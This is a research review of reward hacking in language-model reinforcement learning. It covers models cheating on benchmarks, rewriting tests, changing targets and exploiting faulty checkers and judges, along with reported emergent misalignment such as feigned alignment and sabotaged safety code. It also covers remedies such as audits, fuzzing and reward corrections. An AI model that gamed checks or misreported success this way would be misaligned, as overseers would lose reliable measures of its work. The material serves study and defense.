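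METR reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by trying to obtain the grading criteria. In June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used intermediate submissions to uncover a hidden test suite. On METR's standard set of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model previously evaluated with the same set-up, and METR concluded that the results weren't a reliable measure of its ability.

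A model that cheats on a task can sometimes solve it without cheating. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of those tasks when it had no access to GitHub, which hosted the fixes, so about a third of the copied successes depended on the copying, at least in that one comparison.

The sandbox strongly affects how much cheating an evaluation finds. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8, and judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. When Dan and colleagues ran the newer Claude Opus 5 on their repaired version of the benchmark with the network open, only 5% of attempts contacted a code-hosting site. The two tests used different models, but Dan and colleagues had also changed the sandbox by removing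 the fixes from the project histories.

Researchers found a weakness in grading a patch inside the sandbox where the agent has been working. Some agents that couldn't download a software library built a fake one outside their patch. Their solutions passed in that sandbox but failed when the researchers applied the patch to a clean copy.

These results are only indirect evidence about training. A model that cheats in an evaluation gets no reward for it, and its weights don't change. Its developers may have trained it in sandboxes without the same leak, and its tendency to cheat could come from pretraining, other stages of training or the wording of the task. A model that had learned to exploit one particular training sandbox might also show no sign of it in an evaluation without a similar opportunity.

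Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives more direct evidence about the effects of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this for four pairs of open models, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its designers didn't want. In two of the settings, one test for a programming problem required a wrong answer, and the model could either pass every test anyway or decline to submit.

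The version with reinforcement learning exploited the settings more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Exploitation rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some models had also received other training between the two versions, and some earlier versions weren't capable enough to carry out the more complicated exploits. The researchers suggest the models may have been rewarded for similar behaviour in training, or may have generalised from honest attempts to solve problems. It could be possible to tell which happened from the developers' training rollouts, but not from the evaluations.

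## How training multiplies wrong answers that pass

A base model already gives some probability to wrong responses that the verifier will pass. GRPO gives these responses the same reward as correct ones, so training tends to make both more common. How much more common the wrong responses become depends first on how common both kinds were before training.

### What the ideal policy would do

The ideal policy under a KL penalty, as described earlier, multiplies the probability of every passing response by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. To see why wrong answers get the same boost as right ones, suppose a response from the base model passes with probability $a$, and a response from the trained policy passes with probability $p$. The average reward is then simply $p$. The KL divergence from the base model splits into three parts:

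$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \left[p\log\frac{p}{a} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-a}\right] + p\,D_{\text{acc}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{rej}}.$$

The bracket is the part of the penalty that comes from passing more often. $D_{\text{acc}}$ measures how much the policy has changed the proportions among accepted responses, and $D_{\text{rej}}$ does the same for rejected ones. Changing either set of proportions increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the ideal policy leaves both at zero.

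Suppose the base model is correct 2% of the time and gives wrong answers that the verifier accepts 1% of the time, and the verifier passes every correct response. With a penalty of $\beta \approx 0.145$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 1,000, so the weights are 20 for correct responses, 10 for accepted errors and 0.97 for rejected responses. Dividing by the total gives about 65% correct, 32% accepted errors and 3% rejected. The ratio of correct responses to accepted errors is still two to one.

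| Correct before | Accepted errors before | Correct after | Accepted errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1% | 65% | 32% |
| 2% | 0.001% | 95% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |

In the first row, accuracy rises more than thirtyfold, so training looks like a success even though a third of the responses are now wrong. A weaker penalty wouldn't help, because accuracy can't exceed two thirds while the ratio stays the same. In the second row, the error starts out so rare that it barely matters. In the last row, the model almost never solves the problem, and nearly everything training reinforces is wrong.

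### Why real training leaves that ratio

The penalty in real runs is often tiny or absent, and training takes many small steps instead of jumping to the ideal policy. Moya and colleagues give an example with just three possible responses: one correct, one accepted error and one rejected. Each has its own adjustable weight. With exact gradient steps and no penalty, the logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct responses changes at the rate

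$$(1-p)(p_H - p_G),$$

where $p_G$ is the probability of the correct response, $p_H$ that of the accepted error, and $p$ their sum. Whichever of the two is more common pulls further ahead, because the policy produces it more often and so training reinforces it more often.

Suppose 2% of responses are initially correct and 1% are wrong but pass the verifier. By the time the verifier passes 99% of responses, this rule gives about 97% correct and 2% wrong but passing, so a twofold lead has grown to roughly fiftyfold. Swapping the starting percentages swaps the results, giving about 2% correct and 97% wrong but passing.

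In a neural network, responses share weights, so reinforcing one response also changes the others. To handle this, Moya and colleagues define an average score for each group of responses, $\bar s_S = \nabla_\theta \log \Pr(S)$. This is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the group's log probability fastest. With $G$ for correct responses, $H$ for accepted errors, $N$ for rejected responses, and $q$ for the share of accepted responses that are wrong, they prove that $q$ grows exactly when the sum of two terms, leakage and hack bias, is positive. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference $\bar s_H - \bar s_G$, the two terms are

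$$\text{leakage} = \Delta \cdot (\bar s_G - \bar s_N), \qquad \text{hack bias} = q\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Here, a hack is any wrong answer that the verifier accepts, including an honest mistake. Hack bias is the push that comes from rewarding the hacks themselves. It is never negative, and if the scores stay the same, it grows as hacks become more common.

Leakage comes from rewarding correct responses. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. Suppose most programs that pass, honest or not, come from rollouts that read the test file first. Rewarding the honest ones makes reading the tests more common. If that helps a program that copies the expected outputs even more than it helps an honest program, leakage is positive. Leakage can also be negative, and when it is strong enough to outweigh hack bias, the share of errors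 shrinks.

The condition assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. It also applies only to the current policy, so the share of errors can grow at one point in training and shrink at another.

Accuracy can rise even as the share of wrong answers among passing responses grows. If a verifier passes 10% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong, accuracy is 9%. If it later passes 60% and 40% of those are wrong, accuracy has risen to 36%. Accuracy falls only when the growing share of wrong answers outweighs the rise in passes. For example, if the verifier went on to pass 90% of responses and 70% of those were wrong, accuracy would fall to 27%.

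Moya and colleagues found all of these patterns in small simulated choice problems, in which two thirds of responses passed at the start. When a tenth of the passing responses were wrong, accuracy rose throughout. When three tenths were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell from the beginning.

They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits by a given rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last pair was right and whose other digits were wrong, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint instead of solving the problem. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

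| | Passed by the verifier | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| After 20 rounds of GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |

If the ratio had stayed the same, about 44% of the final responses would have been correct. The three-response example, started from the same figures, would have ended at about 27% correct. The real model did far worse than either, presumably because copying is one simple behavior that works on every prompt, while a correct solution needs six separate replacements. Accuracy fell in all five repeats and in five runs from a different starting mixture.

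The experiment shows that training can make a model abandon correct solutions it already produces. But the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint and used no KL penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often an ordinary model would find such a shortcut.

### Trigger words that earn a reward

In the experiments with decimal sums described earlier, Egashira and colleagues also made the checker accept wrong answers. In some runs it accepted any response containing a certain word, and in others any answer close enough to the correct one. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

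| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those in responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those in responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen's score fell by 3.4 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random. It fell by 85 points when the verifier accepted wrong answers in responses containing the word "python", although few responses contained the word at first.

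The two trigger words led to different results because models had a different habit of responding after each one. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then solved the problem much as before. Soon almost every response passed, so the rollouts in a group all had the same reward and learning stalled. Qwen kept much of its ability, solving 90.0% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

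Models rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, which they had no way to run, followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637, one response gave −33.054. Even with 16 attempts per problem, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the problems.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average advantage of the responses that contain it, calculated with a perfect verifier. A positive value means those responses are right more often than the others. The researchers then trained a separate model for each of several dozen three-word phrases. Four examples show the pattern.

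| Rewarded phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for it learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and it disappeared as the model learned to solve the problems. Even rare phrases spread if they had a positive conditional advantage, because they appeared in correct solutions, and accuracy then stalled.

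This is direct evidence that the errors training can reinforce depend on the model's prior. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, which never wrote "python" during training. The faulty checker therefore never accepted a wrong answer from it, and the model learned about as well as it did with a perfect checker. In another set of runs, the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a set range. This flaw was hard for models to exploit unless the range was wide or close to the length of their usual solutions.

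The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much harm training would do. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing them on only one side of the right value, the checker made fewer mistakes at first. But training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

The effect also depends on how often the trigger earns a reward. When "python" earned one 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it earned one only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and they learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that can't be the whole reason, because conditional advantage depends on true correctness and not on how often the trigger is rewarded. More likely,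 using the trigger competes with solving the problem as a way to earn reward. A trigger that works half the time earns more than solving the problem when the model is right 20% of the time, but less once the model is right more than half the time.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. For "Certainly" and for near misses, using the perfect checker at one step in ten repaired most of the damage. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the trigger usually remained. The models learned to include it in correct solutions, so the faulty checker passed everything and only the perfect one still provided a useful training signal.

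The pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. All these runs used one arithmetic task and triggers the researchers chose, whereas a real verifier may have several weaknesses that depend on the problem as well as the response.

### Contaminated examples and reluctant models

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and those solutions can contain exploits. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, which presents the Countdown number puzzle as a programming task. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depended mainly on whether the test passed, and the researchers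 separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed because o4-mini had cheated by rewriting the test when it couldn't find an answer.

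The models still almost never cheated after this fine-tuning. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning and over 96% in the final evaluation. As they cheated more, they solved fewer puzzles honestly. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated despite seeing the same examples, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Two further experiments suggest that the cheats in the fine-tuning data, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried. When they kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats, models trained on 10% or 20% cheats began cheating sooner than models trained on 5%. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models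 that had resisted cheating at 1.2%, eventually cheated about 80% of the time even at 5%.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target. In one attempt it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, could only reach 175, and changed the target to 175.

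The set-up made cheating easy. The model was told to return both files and that it would be rewarded only if the test passed, so an exploit needed a single edit. Exploits that take more work may appear much more slowly. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open-source AI group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each hinted at in the problem description. The group tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Many of the supposed exploits were honest but faulty attempts that passed because the tests were weak.

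EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B used about 25% and Qwen3-32B less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS-20B used them much more readily, and a sparse reward can reinforce only what a model tries.

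A model can also know about an exploit without trying it often enough for training to reinforce it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to defeat a programming test. One was to end the program with a success code before the tests ran. Afterwards, the models mentioned these exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, but rarely used them.

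In the reinforcement learning that followed, both Olmo models learned to use the exploits, but neither GPT-OSS model did. So the GPT-OSS family picked up cheating easily from EleutherAI's examples but not from these documents. The two results suggest that reward hacking depends on the kind of exposure as well as the model family, so they don't support a simple ranking of which families are prone to it.

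### Selection or invention

Most of this evidence suggests that training selects exploits the model already produces occasionally. The "python" trigger had no effect on the model that never wrote the word, and a small number of cheats in the fine-tuning data greatly changed the results of later reinforcement learning. The findings in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also fit this explanation, since the models' accepted errors were mostly mistakes they already made and their share didn't grow.

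There are also signs that models invent shortcuts during training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both learned to cheat without being shown examples of cheating. OLMo padded its responses to confuse Egashira and colleagues' language detector, which is an unusual way to do arithmetic. In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, shortcuts became common only after about 250 steps of training against the weaker check.

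None of these cases shows that the model could not have produced the exploit before training. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would appear about 53 times in a run as large as DeepSeek's 5.3 million rollouts, but a researcher who sampled the base model 256 times would have a 0.3% chance of seeing it. GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one, so it reinforces such an exploit most on problems where all other rollouts fail.

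A "new" exploit is therefore often just one that was too rare to show up in earlier tests, and the same is true of "new" correct solutions. An exploit that needs many unlikely steps is as hard to find as a long solution, because the reward gives no credit for a partial exploit. This favours short tricks made from familiar actions, such as editing a file or stopping a program early.

Once a trick works, though, training can not only repeat it but also change what the model tries next, so the model can find related tricks that the base model almost never tried. "Selection" is the better description of how an exploit first earns a reward, but it describes what follows less well. To settle the question, researchers would need to save the first successful uses of each exploit and measure how probable they were under the base model, which none of these studies did.

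### Learned hacking outside the training task

A model that learns to cheat on one task can also cheat more on others. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. Among the programs that passed the visible tests, a language-model judge flagged 3% of those from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as cheating. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown, it flagged 38%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%.

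The models mostly wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into their programs, instead of rewriting the test as they had on Countdown, so what carried over was more general than a single trick. However, the two tasks used nearly the same prompt and file format, so this shows transfer only to a similar task. The judge also agreed only moderately well with human reviewers on some of the models.

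In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of transfer in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Versions of its Claude model that had learned to cheat in the company's real programming environments also behaved badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the models pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when harmful behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated tasks.

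Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute designed their experiment as an open replication of this study and published it in March 2026. Besides the runs with artificial documents, they did runs in which they described the exploits in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway at most settings of the KL penalty.

The misalignment was much less consistent. Among the models trained on documents, the highest rate on any test was 65%, for one run of Olmo-7B on Frame Colleague. The same model's rates on the other three tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Most of the overall increase in the Olmo models came from Frame Colleague.

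Olmo-7B showed some misalignment even in control runs where the researchers had disabled the exploits during reinforcement learning, so its increase over this baseline was less clear than Olmo-32B's. Training on the documents alone had already made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned, an effect Anthropic had not found. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat, but its misalignment score fell. Reward hacking can evidently lead to broader misbehaviour, but not reliably in these open models, and nobody yet knows which differences in size, training or environment explain this.

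Of two Olmo-7B runs, the one with the stronger penalty for moving away from the base model cheated about as often, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The researchers don't claim a general effect from so few runs. If the effect is general, a penalty meant to keep training safe could make cheating harder to notice.

A model can also learn to pursue whatever it believes will earn a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, so it behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing, and its pass rate can't show that it is reward-seeking.

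Researchers tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on artificial documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

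| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

These were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. A similar trend appeared with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any document they read.

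The o3 result doesn't show that accepted errors caused the change. Working out what the grader rewards is useful even when the grader is right, so ordinary training could encourage it too. Højmark and colleagues have more direct evidence about cheating from GPT-OSS-120B. The original model's behaviour moved 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, while a version that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards moved 86 points. Because of that deliberate training, the comparison can't be used to estimate how much reward-seeking would result from a run with only occasional accepted errors.

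## Repairing the test and auditing what it accepts

A developer who suspects that a model is exploiting its verifier has a complete record of the training run, including every prompt, rollout, mark and update. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor using this record alone is guaranteed to find the errors the verifier accepted.

### What the training record can't reveal

In the leap-year example, suppose the prompt doesn't say which years the function has to handle. The program that checks only for divisibility by four passes the tests. It is right if the function only has to work from 1901 to 2099, but wrong if it has to work for every year.

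If we train once under each definition, with the same starting model and the same random draws, the first rollouts are identical. The verifier runs the same tests on them and gives the same marks, so the updates are identical too. This repeats at every step until training ends. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore reach the same verdict on both runs, so it either raises a false alarm in one or misses the errors in the other.

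The proof covers any two definitions of correctness that count every rejected response as wrong and disagree only about accepted ones. Recording more doesn't help distinguish them, because the gradients, the probabilities and any further queries to the same verifier are also the same under both.

Even knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help, because a definition of correctness that swaps the right and wrong ones fits the record equally well. A correction that makes errors rarer under one definition makes correct responses rarer under the other. A KL penalty has the same problem. If the divergence from the reference model is $K$, the probability of an accepted error can differ from its reference value by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 10 percentage points for $K = 0.02$. The penalty therefore keeps errors rare only if they were already rare in the reference model.

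The theorem rules out a guarantee, but success is still possible on particular tasks. Someone who knows that the function must handle 1900 can discard one of the two definitions. A monitor that looks for edits to test files also relies on outside knowledge, because it assumes that legitimate solutions don't need such edits.

Gupta and Joshi describe a subtler case, where researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a pattern in Phi-4-mini's internal activity that correlated with taking shortcuts. When they lowered the advantage of rollouts that showed this pattern, the hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9% and accuracy on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The sentence pairs supplied information about shortcuts that the verifier's scores didn't contain.

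### Paying for some correct labels

Moya and colleagues' own remedy is to audit some of the responses that pass, checking whether they are really correct. The training program uses the audits to estimate $\hat h$, the change in the weights that would most increase accepted errors, and the ordinary marks to estimate $\hat g$, the change that would most increase the pass rate.

The simplest correction moves the weights against $\hat h$. But accepted errors are also passes, so this can lower the pass rate and take correct responses down too. The projected correction therefore removes the part of $\hat h$ that lies along $\hat g$ and moves the weights against what remains:

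$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g \cdot \hat h}{\|\hat g\|^2}\,\hat g.$$

For a small step, this part of the update doesn't change the pass rate, so any fall in accepted errors comes with an equal rise in correct responses. If auditors check a random quarter of the accepted responses, counting each error they find four times makes the estimate right on average, though noisier than if they checked them all.

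Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit-replacement task in which a model learned to copy a misleading hint.

| Training method | Correct responses | Accepted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

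Auditing a quarter took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing everything. The projection sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. Under full auditing, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The theorem behind the correction assumes exact gradients, a verifier that never rejects a correct response, audits that cover every accepted error the policy produces, and a correction that stays strong enough throughout training. The experiment suggests that partial coverage can work when the auditors choose responses at random, but the method does not cover kinds of responses that they never examine.

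The digit task was also unusually easy to audit. A program supplied perfect labels, and one habit, copying the hint, could easily produce errors on every prompt, so a few dozen labels were enough to show which direction to correct in. A large software project might have many rare kinds of error, and its auditors might make mistakes. If perfect labels were easy to get, the developer could use them as the reward. The method is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, which is also when its estimates will be noisiest.

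### Looking for bugs before training

Some errors are ordinary software bugs that a developer can find before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests a program with many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote flawed verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured messages that ask another program to do something) and short programs. Ray then graded the same responses with a stricter version of each verifier. Any response that passed the flawed version but failed the strict one was a sign of a possible exploit.

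Ray then fixed the flaws one at a time. The table shows the single fix that removed the most errors in each case.

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted at first | Most effective fix | Accepted before and after that fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic answers | 83% | Require a marked final answer | 83% to 23% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Check the values, not just the field names | 75% to 37% |
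| Short programs | 55% | Ignore printed text and check returned values | 55% to 26% |

With all the fixes in place, none of the wrong responses passed. That is less impressive than it sounds, since Ray had chosen both the bugs and the responses that exposed them.

Tests of existing software are more informative. Math-Verify accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer, and a stricter checker built on SymPy rejected them. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses. The drop in accepted responses, from 50 to 40 out of 100, therefore came entirely from rejecting the ten wrong ones, although Ray presents it as a drawback of strictness. The stricter checker might reject correct responses if the answers were more varied, because it failed to parse 24 responses and Math-Verify only 10.

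A simple search using only the rewards as feedback found an exploit of the flawed arithmetic verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. The search chose from a fixed pool of response templates, and Ray didn't train a language model, so the result doesn't show how quickly one would find the same bugs during training. The exercise ran on an ordinary computer and took little compute compared with a training run. Fuzzing can catch systematic errors, but only of kinds that somebody has thought to generate. It complements stronger test suites and audits of the starting model's solutions, but it won't find errors in the answer key.

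### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who can't fix a verifier may still be able to measure how often it is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived two ways to use such measurements, both of which assume that the errors are random.

The backward correction replaces each mark $\tilde r$ with

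$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, so $J$ = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 for a pass and −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14 for a failure. Correct responses then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, but dividing by a small $J$ magnifies the noise.

The forward correction needs only $\rho^-$, the rate at which the test rejects correct answers. It gives a pass the weight $\rho^-$ and a failure the weight $\rho^- - 1$, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training pushes only against wrong responses.

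To estimate $\rho^-$ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose a checker passes 600 of 1,000 answers, and the small model rechecks 40 of the 400 rejected ones and overturns six. That suggests about 60 wrongly rejected answers in all, which gives an estimated $\rho^-$ of 60/660, or about 9%.

Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

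The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. Random errors with a positive $J$ only shrink the average update by the factor $J$. The backward correction restores the update's size, which matters if a KL penalty opposes the update. The forward correction leaves the update smaller by the same factor. Its benefit may come from replacing GRPO's usual normalisation, so that the model still gets an update when every rollout in a group fails.

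Both methods are also limited because they assume that errors are random. Zhu and Kang built answer keys from a model's own mistakes. With these keys, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction on wrong answers that the test accepts and a policy can learn to produce.

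### Giving rejected answers a second chance

Xu and colleagues developed TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, to catch correct answers that the rule-based checker rejects. It rechecks only the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi put the improvement at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with about 6% more time per training step. A similar combination of rules and a model gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but improved training by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

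A second check can also accept wrong answers that the rules had correctly rejected. Huang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On average, 79% of the answers the model approved were correct, and it approved 59% of the correct ones. If 60 of 400 rejected answers were correct, a model with those rates would recover about 35 of them and accept about nine wrong ones. This could be worthwhile if the nine errors were random. Gupta and Joshi found no published rate of accepted errors for TinyV.

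### Why a learned judge can be easier to exploit

A rule-based checker gives no reward when it finds no answer. A language-model judge assesses whether the response looks correct, so it can accept wording that resembles the start of a careful solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the trained model stopped answering the questions, and 94.26% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

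The phrase is an almost ideal exploit because it is short, language models already produce it, and it works on any problem. An answer checker that rejects 10% of correct solutions wastes some training signal, but the model still has to solve problems to earn a reward. Replacing the checker with a judge may get those solutions accepted, but it may also let the model earn the full reward without solving anything.

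Using the judge only as a second check doesn't remove the danger, because when the rules reject an empty phrase, it still goes to the judge. When Huang and colleagues trained this way with a fine-tuned judge, the reward diverged from a trusted score at around step 450.

Judges differ in how easily they can be fooled. Single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The larger judges were not consistently harder to fool. Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while models that directly classify an answer as right or wrong held up well.

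Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for tokens that fooled a judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of accepted errors fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses caused by such errors recurred. But a new search found tokens that still fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The policy in those runs didn't find those tokens, though a stronger policy or a longer run might.

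### Permission to cheat

Developers can also try to limit the harm from exploits they fail to prevent. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic's researchers changed one line of the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%.

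A plausible explanation is that the prompt changes what the model learns from the reward. If developers ask for an honest solution, rewarding an exploit also rewards disregarding their wishes, and that habit can spread to other situations. If they allow exploits, the model is following instructions when it uses one. In Golechha and colleagues' runs, the prompts instead told models not to use exploits that training then rewarded.

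The change takes almost no effort, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. A model that passes by cheating still hasn't learned the task. It is also unclear how much other developers would gain, because reward hacking did not consistently lead to wider misalignment in Golechha and colleagues' open models.

### Whether a fixed verifier can last

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team argues that repairs like these are temporary. Every verifier is a proxy for what people want, and people often can't say what they want until they see a solution that gets it wrong. In training, the model learns to exploit the difference between the proxy and the intention, and a more capable model can find more ways to do so. The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Developers would have to keep improving the verifier along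 with the model.

Part of the argument is that no kind of verifier is easy to run at scale, hard to exploit and broad in what it checks. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what a user wants. Language-model judges also scale easily and cover more, but models learn to exploit them. Human experts cover more and are hard to exploit, but they can't grade millions of rollouts.

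The team's main evidence comes from the monitor that penalised suspicious coding rollouts. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of rollouts, and new tricks that kept appearing went onto the monitor's list. Flagged passes almost disappeared. But the team compared this monitor only with no monitor, so the result doesn't show that a monitor with a fixed list would have failed.

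The team's work on web pages has the same limitation. Models trained against a judge given code and screenshots learned to write longer and longer code. A better judge, given recordings of the page in use, avoided this problem, but it didn't have to keep changing.

A verifier can be hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition without training ever exploiting it, although the Qwen team also calls reward hacking inevitable under any imperfect reward, citing their work. In Zhang's experiments with weak test suites, the share of accepted errors didn't grow, though the models were small.

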